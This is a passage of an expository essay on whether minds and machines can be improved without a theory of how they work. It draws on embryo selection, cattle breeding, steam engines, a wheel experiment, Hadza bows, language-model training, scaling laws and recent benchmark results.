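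There is also a good reason why evolution did not produce an equivalent of the decoder. Natural selection had no electrodes and no way to fit a statistical model to the activity of one person's brain. The lack of an evolved equivalent is therefore weak evidence against large gains from stimulation, though this doesn't show that stimulation will produce them.

Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge also provides an alternative explanation for the small gains so far, which proponents of the objection from complexity attribute to our ignorance. If natural selection has already made most of the easy improvements, even someone who understood the brain perfectly might find few simple changes that helped. She would have to make larger changes or use tools that evolution lacked. We cannot determine from the trials of drugs and training how much of the difficulty comes from ignorance and how much from the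 lack of easy improvements.

### Choosing embryos

Many genetic differences between people each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and natural selection has not removed the less favourable versions. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, could in principle choose embryos with more of the favourable versions.

They would do so with a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. To build one, researchers compare the genomes and test results of large numbers of people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher or lower results. They don't need to know what any of the variants does in the brain. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a clinic first removes a few cells from each embryo five to seven days after fertilisation and reads their DNA.

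If the score predicts a share R² of the variance in IQ, the predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points. Siblings differ less than strangers do because they draw their genes from the same two parents. If people choose their partners at random with respect to these genes, the variance of the predictions is half as large among siblings, so the standard deviation is 15 × √(R²/2) points.

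The remaining question is how far the best of several embryos will be above the average. If i is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the expected gain is

i × 15 × √(R²/2).

For ten embryos, i is 1.54. With a score that predicts 5 per cent of the variance, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain.

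| Embryos (n) | Expected maximum (i) | Expected gain when R² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 points |

A score that predicted 20 per cent of the variance would double the gain from ten embryos to 7.3 points.

Real gains would be smaller than these. The formula assumes that the score reflects only the effects of the embryo's own genes, but researchers usually construct scores by comparing people from different families. Parents who have variants associated with success at school may also read to their children more. The score then includes part of the benefit of growing up in such a home, which a child would get whichever embryo the parents chose. If half of the score's apparent effect came from such sources, the gain from ten embryos would fall from 3.7 points to 1.8.

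*Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* adds that a polygenic score developed in one population or environment may predict poorly in another. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and the one with the best score may not lead to a birth.

In 2019, Ehud Karavani and his colleagues published the best-known estimate of the real gain, about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. The formula above gives the same gain for five embryos and a score that predicts 4 per cent of the variance. Karavani and his colleagues also examined real families with many grown-up children. In most of them, the child with the highest polygenic score for height was not the tallest.

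An individual child's intelligence would be just as uncertain. If the IQs of siblings correlate at about 0.5, they typically differ from their family's average by 10 or 11 points. With an expected gain of 3.7 points, the chosen child would therefore still have more than a one in three chance of scoring below the average the parents could have expected without embryo selection.

Parents who select embryos are choosing among siblings, so tests within families show how much of a polygenic score's predictive power remains. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examines scores for breast cancer risk in both families and embryos. Polygenic scores predict less well among relatives than in the general population, and the differences between the embryos were usually modest. Nobody has yet followed selected embryos long enough to learn whether these differences would affect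 a child's health. According to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, professional societies have warned that the method is not ready for clinics.

The method still counts against the objection. If its gains are real, parents could raise a child's expected intelligence, even if only by a point or two, using statistical knowledge alone.

### What happened to dairy cows

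Breeders have been selecting dairy cattle in a similar way for much longer. They recorded how much milk each bull's daughters produced and used artificial insemination to give the best bulls thousands more daughters. The average American dairy cow now produces more than four times as much milk as in 1950, in large part because of breeding, though better feeding and care also contributed. Since 2009, American breeders have also had official predictions based on DNA, which work on the same principle as polygenic scores.

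For decades, however, breeders paid far more attention to milk than to fertility, and the cows became harder to get pregnant. A cow that produces a lot of milk after calving uses up her body's reserves when she needs to conceive again, so genes that increased milk production tended to reduce fertility.

Breeders eventually addressed the decline in fertility without fully understanding cow biology. In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture began to rate bulls on how readily their daughters became pregnant. Breeders took these ratings into account, and the decline stopped and partly reversed. But they could do this only after they had noticed the problem and found a way to measure it.

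Selecting embryos for intelligence could have similar hidden side effects, and they would take much longer to find. A farmer knows within a few years whether a cow is fertile. If embryos with high scores for intelligence also had a higher risk of a disease of middle age, nobody would see the effect for about fifty years. Parents would also find it harder than farmers to judge whether selection had worked, because farmers can measure how much milk a cow produces.

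### Small gains and repeated gains

Cattle breeders achieved a long series of improvements in which each generation started from the level of the last. An intelligence explosion would require such a series, but the trials with people did not produce one.

Most of the methods tried on people can't produce an intelligence explosion. A second year of school may raise a child's score again, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up, and they suspect the gains eventually level off. The child's own children will have to start school from the beginning. A drug's effect ends when it leaves the body, and taking more may not help, because the best dose differs from one ability to another. A decoder that prevents lapses of memory can't provide further improvement once the lapses are gone.

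Gains from embryo selection could accumulate, because children inherit the selected genes and pass them on. If both parents came from selected embryos, their own embryos would start about 3.7 IQ points higher on average, under the formula's generous assumptions. Four generations, or about a century, would add 15 points. If IQ followed the normal curve at the extremes, the most intelligent of eight billion people would score about 195. An average family would need 26 generations, or about 650 years, to reach that level.

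Even this assumes that the score keeps its predictive power. As selection makes the favourable variants more common, fewer differences remain to select from, and the old estimates become less accurate. Cattle breeders solve this by continually adding new records. Geneticists could do the same with people, but they would have to wait for each generation to grow old enough to take the tests.

Much of this delay is unrelated to the complexity of the mind. People take decades to grow up and have children, and no ethical researcher would breed them selectively or risk damaging their brains in an experiment. Even geneticists who understood every neuron perfectly would have to wait about 25 years for each generation.

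## Machines improved before they were explained: steam engines and a wheel experiment

Engineers can improve an engine without waiting 25 years for the next generation. The steam engine is the usual example of a machine that people improved before they explained it. Engineers made it about sixteen times as efficient between the 1760s and the 1840s, and physicists worked out the theory of its efficiency only afterwards.

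### From Newcomen to Cornwall

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which lifted the pump rods at the other end of a beam. Engineers came to judge such engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel (about 84 pounds) of coal.

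For half a century the engine hardly improved. The engineer William Pole wrote in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) that people who tried to save fuel worked only on the boiler, and that all of them failed. John Smeaton, a civil engineer, did better by experimenting. According to Technics History's *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), Smeaton designed a small engine for tests in 1765, measured its load and power, and found better ways to make the seals and work the valves. In 1775 he replaced two older engines at Chacewater in Cornwall with one of his own. By his account, which Pole repeats, the ratio of its duty to theirs was 7 to 4.

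In Newcomen's engine, cold water cooled the cylinder at every stroke, and the next charge of steam had to heat it up again. James Watt changed the design itself by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. Smeaton compared the two designs and concluded that Watt's engines had double the duty of his own.

After Watt, engineers in Cornwall used steam at higher pressure and closed the valve early in the stroke, so the steam already in the cylinder did the rest of the work by expanding. They had a strong motive to save fuel because Cornwall has no coal and had to ship it from Wales. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, duty rose from 20 million to 90 million between 1810 and 1840.

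| Engines | Date | Duty (millions) | Share of the coal's heat turned into useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines near Newcastle, average of 15 | 1769 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Older Newcomen engines in Cornwall | 1770s | 7.0 | 0.8% |
| Newcomen engines with Smeaton's improvements | 1770s | about 10 | 1.1% |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, average of 17 | 1793 | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| Cornish engines | 1840 | about 90 | 10% |

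The last column is based on the assumption that the heat from a bushel of good coal could raise about 900 million pounds by one foot if all of that heat were turned into work. The 1840 figure is probably for the best engines rather than the average engine.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, but few people read it. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) turned his theory into modern thermodynamics around 1850. In *Data for engineering design*, the economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari dates the rapid progress in Cornwall to 1811–1846, so it ended before Clausius and Thomson had developed the theory.

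### What the engineers did know

All of these people had some knowledge to work from. Newcomen's engine depended on the discovery that air has pressure, which Torricelli, Pascal and Boyle had established by experiment in the previous century.

Watt knew more. In 1763, as an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, he had to repair a model of a Newcomen engine that used up its steam after a few strokes. Part of the trouble was its size, since a model one-fifth as long as the original has five times as much surface for its volume and so loses a larger share of its heat. But Watt also measured how much steam the model used and found that steam gives up a surprising amount of heat when it condenses. The chemist Joseph Black, who had discovered this "latent heat", explained it to him. Watt therefore knew where the engine wasted heat, although he had no correct theory of how heat becomes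 work. Like the driver who knows that grip depends on the tyres, he understood the machine only partly, but well enough to see which part to change.

The Cornish engineers had less theory to guide them. Nuvolari explains that people still thought of the engine as driven by vapour pressure, and the engineers knew no principle that could explain how much coal they saved by letting high-pressure steam expand.

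The existing theory of heat led some people to doubt real improvements. In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer told the Institution of Civil Engineers that the Cornish figures must be wrong because they exceeded "the limits Nature has assigned steam". He relied on the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that passes through an engine without being used up. The theory was false, and the engines were as good as their owners claimed. Most manufacturers in the north of England still kept their low-pressure engines until at least the late 1840s, partly because they distrusted the Cornish results. Anyone who waited for an explanation before adopting the new engines paid for a lot of unnecessary coal.

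### Changing one thing at a time

Smeaton's method, which he had already used on waterwheels, is now called parameter variation. An engineer lists a machine's adjustable features, varies one while holding the others fixed, measures the results, keeps the best setting and moves on to the next. Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering, argued that engineers use such systematic data to work around the lack of a scientific theory.

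If a machine has ten features with five possible settings each, testing one feature at a time takes fifty trials, while testing every combination would take nearly ten million. But as with the sliders on the mixing desk, the best setting for one feature may depend on the others.

Steam pressure and the timing of the valve are a good example. Suppose that friction and the vapour left in the condenser together resist the piston with a constant 8 pounds per square inch. Steam enters at pressure P, and the valve closes when the piston has covered 1/E of its stroke, so the steam expands to E times its volume. In a simplified calculation, the work done by a given amount of steam is proportional to

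1 + ln E − 8E/P.

The 1 is the work done while steam is entering, ln E is the extra work done as the steam expands, and 8E/P is the work lost to resistance. The table gives the results relative to an engine with low-pressure steam and no expansion.

| Steam pressure | Valve open for the whole stroke | Closed at one-half | Closed at one-sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pounds per square inch | 1.0 | 1.4 | Engine stops |
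| 48 pounds per square inch | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

An engineer who starts with low-pressure steam and tests the valve first will choose to close it at one-half. If she then tests the pressure, she will raise it and reach 2.7. She gets to 3.6 only if she tests the valve again, even though closing it at one-sixth stopped the engine the first time. She can do all this without the formula, but she needs to suspect that her earlier result may no longer hold.

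Engineers in Cornwall also shared their results. From 1811, mine owners paid for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed the design and duty of the county's pumping engines. A counter in a locked box recorded each engine's strokes, which made its performance hard to exaggerate. Engineers could see which of their rivals' designs did best and build on them. Nuvolari found that Cornwall's share of British steam engine patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent afterwards, just when its engines were improving fastest. He takes this as a sign that the engineers had come to prefer sharing to patenting.

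### Does improvement stall without a theory?

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, takes a position between accepting the objection from complexity and rejecting it outright. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he calls the knowledge behind a technique its "epistemic base". People can discover a technique by luck, with hardly any idea why it works, and improve it for a while. But if the base is narrow, he argues, the improvements soon run out, because nobody can tell which changes are worth trying or how to adapt the technique to a new purpose. On his account, sustained growth began in the nineteenth century partly because the base had widened.

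Vaccination fits this pattern. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox protects people against smallpox, but he didn't know that microbes cause disease. Doctors could do little to extend the idea to other diseases until Louis Pasteur developed new vaccines from about 1880. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a general reason to expect such delays. Someone can copy a technique without knowing why it works, but if the materials or the task change, she will often need to know why to adjust it. This matters for an intelligence explosion because the system to be improved is different every time.

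The history of the steam engine gives Mokyr some support. Nuvolari reports that the Cornish engines ran into diminishing returns after about 1846. Thermodynamics then supplied an upper limit on efficiency, which no amount of testing could have done. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂ can turn at most a share 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. For steam at 137°C (its temperature at 48 pounds per square inch) and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 24 per cent. The theory therefore showed that a good Cornish engine could still be improved, and that hotter steam would raise the limit. In the 1850s the shipbuilder John Elder, who was in touch with the thermodynamicist William Rankine, built marine engines that used far less coal by expanding the steam in two cylinders, one after the other.

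But the same history also counts against him. Smeaton ended the longest stall with measurements, not with a theory of heat. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) traces Elder's two-cylinder design back to the eighteenth-century Cornishman Jonathan Hornblower. And the slowdown after 1846 may have had other causes, such as the limited strength of the boilers ironworkers could then make.

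The width of an epistemic base is also hard to measure. A defender of Mokyr can always say that the base must have been wide enough if a technique kept improving, and too narrow if it stalled. To test the claim, historians would have to first judge how much people knew about a technique, and only then look at whether it kept improving.

*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) offers a different explanation of why improvement stalls. Every tool relies on certain natural effects, which limit how far people can improve it. A hunter can sharpen a wooden spear until the point becomes so thin that it breaks. To do better he needs a new effect, such as hardening the wood in a fire. Sometimes people understand the new effect, but they can also find it by accident. Monkeys that smash stones to eat the powder produce sharp flakes without meaning to, and our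 ancestors may have discovered cutting edges in a similar way. On this view, a theory is one way to find new effects when a technique has stalled.

If Mokyr is right, trial and error should raise intelligence for a while, but progress should then slow until somebody explains why the changes worked. If Derex is right, a lucky discovery could restart progress without an explanation, but nobody could count on such a discovery.

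### The wheel experiment

Historians can only infer what Smeaton or Watt understood, but an experiment published in 2019 by Maxime Derex and his colleagues measured improvement and understanding separately. It used a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible arrangements.

The participants were students in Lille, grouped into chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the last two arrangements the previous person had tried, with their speeds. Participants earned more money if their own wheels and the next person's were fast.

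The wheel's speed depends on two things. It speeds up more easily if the weights are close to the centre, and it gets a better start if they are unevenly placed, so that gravity helps turn it. After their five attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel went about 154, so the chains had made more than two-thirds of the possible improvement. Scores on the test did not rise, averaging 4.6 out of ten for the first person and 4.5 for the fifth.

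In another 14 chains, participants also wrote a theory of the wheel for the next person. Speeds rose about as much as before, so the theories did not noticeably help. Of the 56 people who received a theory, only six received one that covered both principles. Fifteen received one about how close the weights should be to the centre, and they mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on test questions about that principle and worse on questions about the other. The incomplete theory had narrowed what they tried, much as some engineers had dismissed the Cornish results because of the caloric theory.

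### What did the test of understanding measure?

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues thought the test was faulty. They explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was never the right answer to any of the ten questions. Participants who assumed that the three answers would be right about equally often would have chosen it several times and lost marks each time. This would lower everybody's score, which does not by itself hide an improvement but makes a small one harder to detect.

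Osiurak's group rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without that option, and added a comparison group that had never used the wheel. In their results, published in 2021, understanding and speed both rose along the chains.

A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and also found that wheels got faster (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They used Derex's ten questions without the "no difference" option, and the scores were unrelated to how fast a person's wheels were. But when they marked the written theories on a scale from 0 to 4, the theories improved by about 0.4 points with each of the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. They concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked participants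 to compare wheels, when they had practised building them.

The later experiments are good evidence that the participants learned something about how the wheel works, but they do not show that this understanding caused the gains. Someone who inherits a fast wheel can see how its weights are arranged and may work out from that why it is fast, in which case the improvement came before the explanation. Derex and his colleagues also noted that their participants did not search at random, since even people with poor scores tended to put the weights in sensible places.

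The experiment's bigger limitation as evidence about the Singularity is that the wheel has a best arrangement. Derex points out that once a chain has found it, no further improvement is possible. The experiment can show that people improve a machine beyond their understanding of it, but not that they could keep doing so through a series of new designs.

### Bow makers

The wheel was a laboratory toy, but Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied a tool that people depend on for food, the hunting bow of the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how they interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the wood. They compared the answers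 with what engineers know about bows.

The bow makers understood only some of these relationships. Some of their choices seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to improve the bow's performance. Older men did not understand bows significantly better than younger ones, and no small group of experts stood out. Yet their bows are powerful and work on many kinds of prey.

The study shows that people can make an excellent and complicated tool while only partly understanding how it works. It is weaker evidence about how the bow came to be improved, because the people who made the important changes lived long ago and may have understood them better than their descendants do. Harris thinks neither extreme is right, since the makers did understand the mechanics of some parts.

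### Would trial and error work on minds?

Trial and error was so effective on the wheel because each trial took little effort, the result appeared at once, speed was exactly what the participants wanted to increase, and only two principles were involved.

The steam engine met these conditions less well. Nuvolari stresses that building a pumping engine was risky, and that its performance depended on the boiler, steam pressure, engine and pumps together. To compensate, Smeaton experimented on a small engine, and the *Reporter* let each mine learn from trials that others had paid for. Mine owners wanted to pump water with less coal, and duty measured almost exactly that. Watt's firm based its charges on a comparison with the old engines' duty. But duty left out the cost of repairs, and high-pressure steam put more strain on the boilers.

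Living human brains meet none of the four conditions well, as the attempts to raise human intelligence showed. Trials could be far cheaper for a mind that runs as a computer program than they were in Cornwall, because engineers can experiment on copies and automate the search. Feedback would still be slow for abilities that a short test cannot measure.

Finding a good measure of intelligence would be harder, because nobody has an equivalent of the counter in the locked box. Smeaton would have learned something about his engine's use of coal from every test, even if he had run a million. A poor proxy for intelligence becomes more dangerous when trials are quick, because a fast search will find more of the changes that raise the score without improving intelligence.

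Nobody knows whether intelligence is nearly decomposable. If the parts of a mind interact as pressure and valve timing do, people can still improve the mind by testing one change at a time, but they will have to repeat old tests after each important change, and so in every generation of an intelligence explosion.

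## Large neural networks, which are trained rather than designed

Billions of numbers, called parameters, determine how a large neural network behaves. Engineers improve the network by running a training procedure that adjusts the parameters together, rather than by choosing each one, and they do not know what most of them do. The best-known networks trained this way are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models are the most direct test so far of whether people can build an intelligent system before they have a theory of intelligence.

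### How a language model is made

Developers start with an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that the network will perform. Most language models use the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention combines a token's list with those of earlier tokens, so "bank" gets a different list after "river" than after "savings". After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

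At first these probabilities are useless, because developers set the parameters at random. The next stage is pretraining, in which the network processes text, often trillions of tokens according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Most of this text comes from the web, and developers first remove menus, boilerplate and duplicate pages. At each position, the training program compares the network's prediction with the token that follows. If the network gave that token a probability p, the error is −ln p. The error is zero if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

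Gradient descent then reduces the error. For each parameter w, the program calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error L would rise if w increased slightly. It then moves w a small distance in the opposite direction:

w → w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a toy network has one parameter, w, and gives the correct token a probability of 1/(1 + e^−w). If w starts at 0, the probability is 0.5 and the error is 0.69. The slope of the error is −0.5, so with a learning rate of 1, w rises to 0.5. The probability is now 0.62 and the error 0.47. A second step raises the probability to 0.71 and lowers the error to 0.35. The training program has improved the network without any information about what w represents.

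A real network has billions of parameters. Testing them one at a time, like the sliders on the mixing desk, would take billions of trials for every step. A method called backpropagation avoids this by working backwards through the layers and calculating all the slopes in one pass. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) assumes that this pass takes only about twice as much computing as the prediction itself.

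A pretrained network can continue a piece of text, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. The network makes many attempts at a task, and either a second network trained on people's preferences or an automatic check, such as running computer code through a set of tests, scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the high-scoring attempts more likely. If a network solves a maths problem in 3 attempts out of 16, training reinforces whatever those three had in common. The developers don't have to know whether that was a better method or a lucky guess.

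### Where understanding ends

Developers understand the training procedure much as a clockmaker understands her clock. They specified every operation, and calculus explains why each adjustment to the network, if small enough, reduces the error on the text the network has just processed.

They know less about why some settings work better than others, and here their knowledge is closer to what the baker knows about her dough. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each adjustment, by "well-tested heuristics" and took other settings from earlier experiments.

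Developers know least about the finished network. They can read every parameter, copy the network, change any part of it and run it again, but the parameters have no labels. Jonas and Kording had a similar problem with the microprocessor they studied, because they could not tell how it worked from its complete wiring. But a trained network, unlike the chip, has no human designers who could explain how it works.

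Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks produce their answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not match its actual calculation.

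This is real mechanistic understanding, but there isn't much of it. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. Knowing how a model works is also not always what helps most in practice. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A simple statistical classifier did better on unfamiliar requests than classifiers based on features found by a leading interpretability method.

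### Scaling laws

Developers can usually afford to train a large model only once, so they need to predict the result from cheaper experiments. They do this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small models to predict the performance of very large ones.

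The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the average error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. After "She ordered a glass of", for example, several words are reasonable. The second term is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited training.

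Their original values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked these in *Chinchilla Scaling* by recovering 240 of the results from a published chart, where each dot's colour showed the error. They found that the values fitted badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own values were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

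The table uses these corrected values. The last column converts the error into the geometric average of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct next token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing, relative to the first row | Predicted error | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 2.17 | 11.4% |
| 70 billion | 140 billion | 10 | 2.07 | 12.6% |
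| 22 billion | 443 billion | 10 | 2.05 | 12.8% |
| 700 billion | 140 billion | 100 | 2.03 | 13.2% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.97 | 13.9% |

Increasing a network's parameters tenfold while keeping the data the same lowers its error by 0.10, or about 5 per cent. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only 0.045. Dividing the extra computing evenly between parameters and data works better, but the gains still shrink.

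This is very precise statistical knowledge. Developers can forecast how much a larger network will reduce the error without knowing what it will do differently. Chalmers expected machine learning to be an extendible method, and it is in the limited sense that developers can keep reducing the error by adding parameters, data and computing. But the formula describes errors in predicting text, and a lower error is not the same as more intelligence.

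### When the laws were wrong

Statistical knowledge can also be precise but wrong. An earlier scaling law, published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. So developers built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

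Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens for each parameter. They traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which developers reduce as training proceeds. Kaplan's group had reduced it on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model named Chinchilla with the same amount of computing as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Researchers thus corrected the mistake through better experiments, as Smeaton had with the steam engine, without needing a theory of how the networks think.

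Researchers have revised the 2022 work too. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that its parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter still held. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) also counts the computation needed to run a model after training, which favours smaller models trained for longer.

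Other revisions change the formula itself. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, note that it gives an infinite error for a network with no training data, although a network that guessed evenly among 32,000 tokens would have an error of only 10.4. The formula also implies that a larger network is always better, but a network that is too large for its data can memorise the examples and do worse on new ones. When Bryant and Liu trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images, the best size was about 250,000 parameters. Their new formula also distinguishes fresh data from repeated data. In 16 of 18 tests, it predicted the results of larger experiments better than five rival formulas did. However, researchers still use the 2022 version, for example in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026).

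Nobody has established why scaling laws hold. Hoffmann and colleagues based the form of their equation on learning theory, which suggests exponents of one-half for simple networks, but they measured clearly lower exponents. One popular explanation is that the pattern comes from language, where word frequencies follow a similar mathematical law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) tested this by training small transformers on data with no such law, random walks through a random network of about 8,000 points. The error still fell in the same way, so the pattern cannot depend entirely on the statistics of language.

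Barkeshli and colleagues add that the 2022 formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than other methods. They suggest replacing it with predictions from another neural network, which would be more accurate but explain even less. But they think a theory could be valuable. Someone who knew what determines the exponents might learn how far developers can raise them, and so make training more efficient. Mokyr's argument about the steam engine would lead us to expect this too.

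### What the models can do

Developers can't tell from a fall in prediction error what a model will be able to do, so they also test its abilities. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the scores attainable on six tests with a given amount of pretraining.

Scores on some of the hardest tests rose very quickly in 2025 and 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent.

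These two figures come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 problems at this level, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all the benchmark's problems. But the corrections cannot explain most of the increase. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would still have scored 58 per cent, far above the earlier score of 5 per cent.

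ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier in 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the newer model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

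The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A second harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting, much higher than on its highest setting with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

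TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score on that same harness, 62.7 per cent. The gain is still very large, but the episode shows how easily a score can measure something other than the model.

### Do these models refute the objection?

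Language models are strong evidence against Allen and Greaves's claim that a theory of cognition must come first. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that gradient descent does not require people to understand intelligence.

A critic can reply that language models get their intelligence from people. About 30 per cent of Chinchilla's training text came from books, 55 per cent from web pages, 10 per cent from news and the rest from computer code and Wikipedia. People wrote almost all of this text, using intelligence that natural selection had already produced. On this view, developers have found a way to copy human abilities, much as brain emulation would, and copying does not produce abilities beyond the human level.

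The reply is right about where the abilities came from, but nobody needed a theory to copy them, so it doesn't show that a theory has to come first. It gives a stronger reason to doubt that such networks can exceed human intelligence. A network that predicted human text perfectly would have reached the error E, and more pretraining on the same kind of text could not improve it. The supply of text is also limited. Bryant and Liu note that developers of the largest models are starting to reuse data as text from the web runs out. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a network with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens.

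Even so, predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a network would have to factorise it, which is much harder. Human text therefore doesn't strictly limit a network to human abilities, though training may not produce an ability like this one.

Reinforcement learning offers a more practical way past the limit, because a program can check a proof or run code without comparing it with anything a person wrote. It works best where such checks exist, as in mathematics and programming. There is no quick automatic check for whether a business strategy or a theory of history is good.

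Critics also point out that the models' abilities are uneven. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet on the Standard harness it scored 7.8 per cent on games that ordinary people can solve. Some of this unevenness came from the harness. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. With a similar harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

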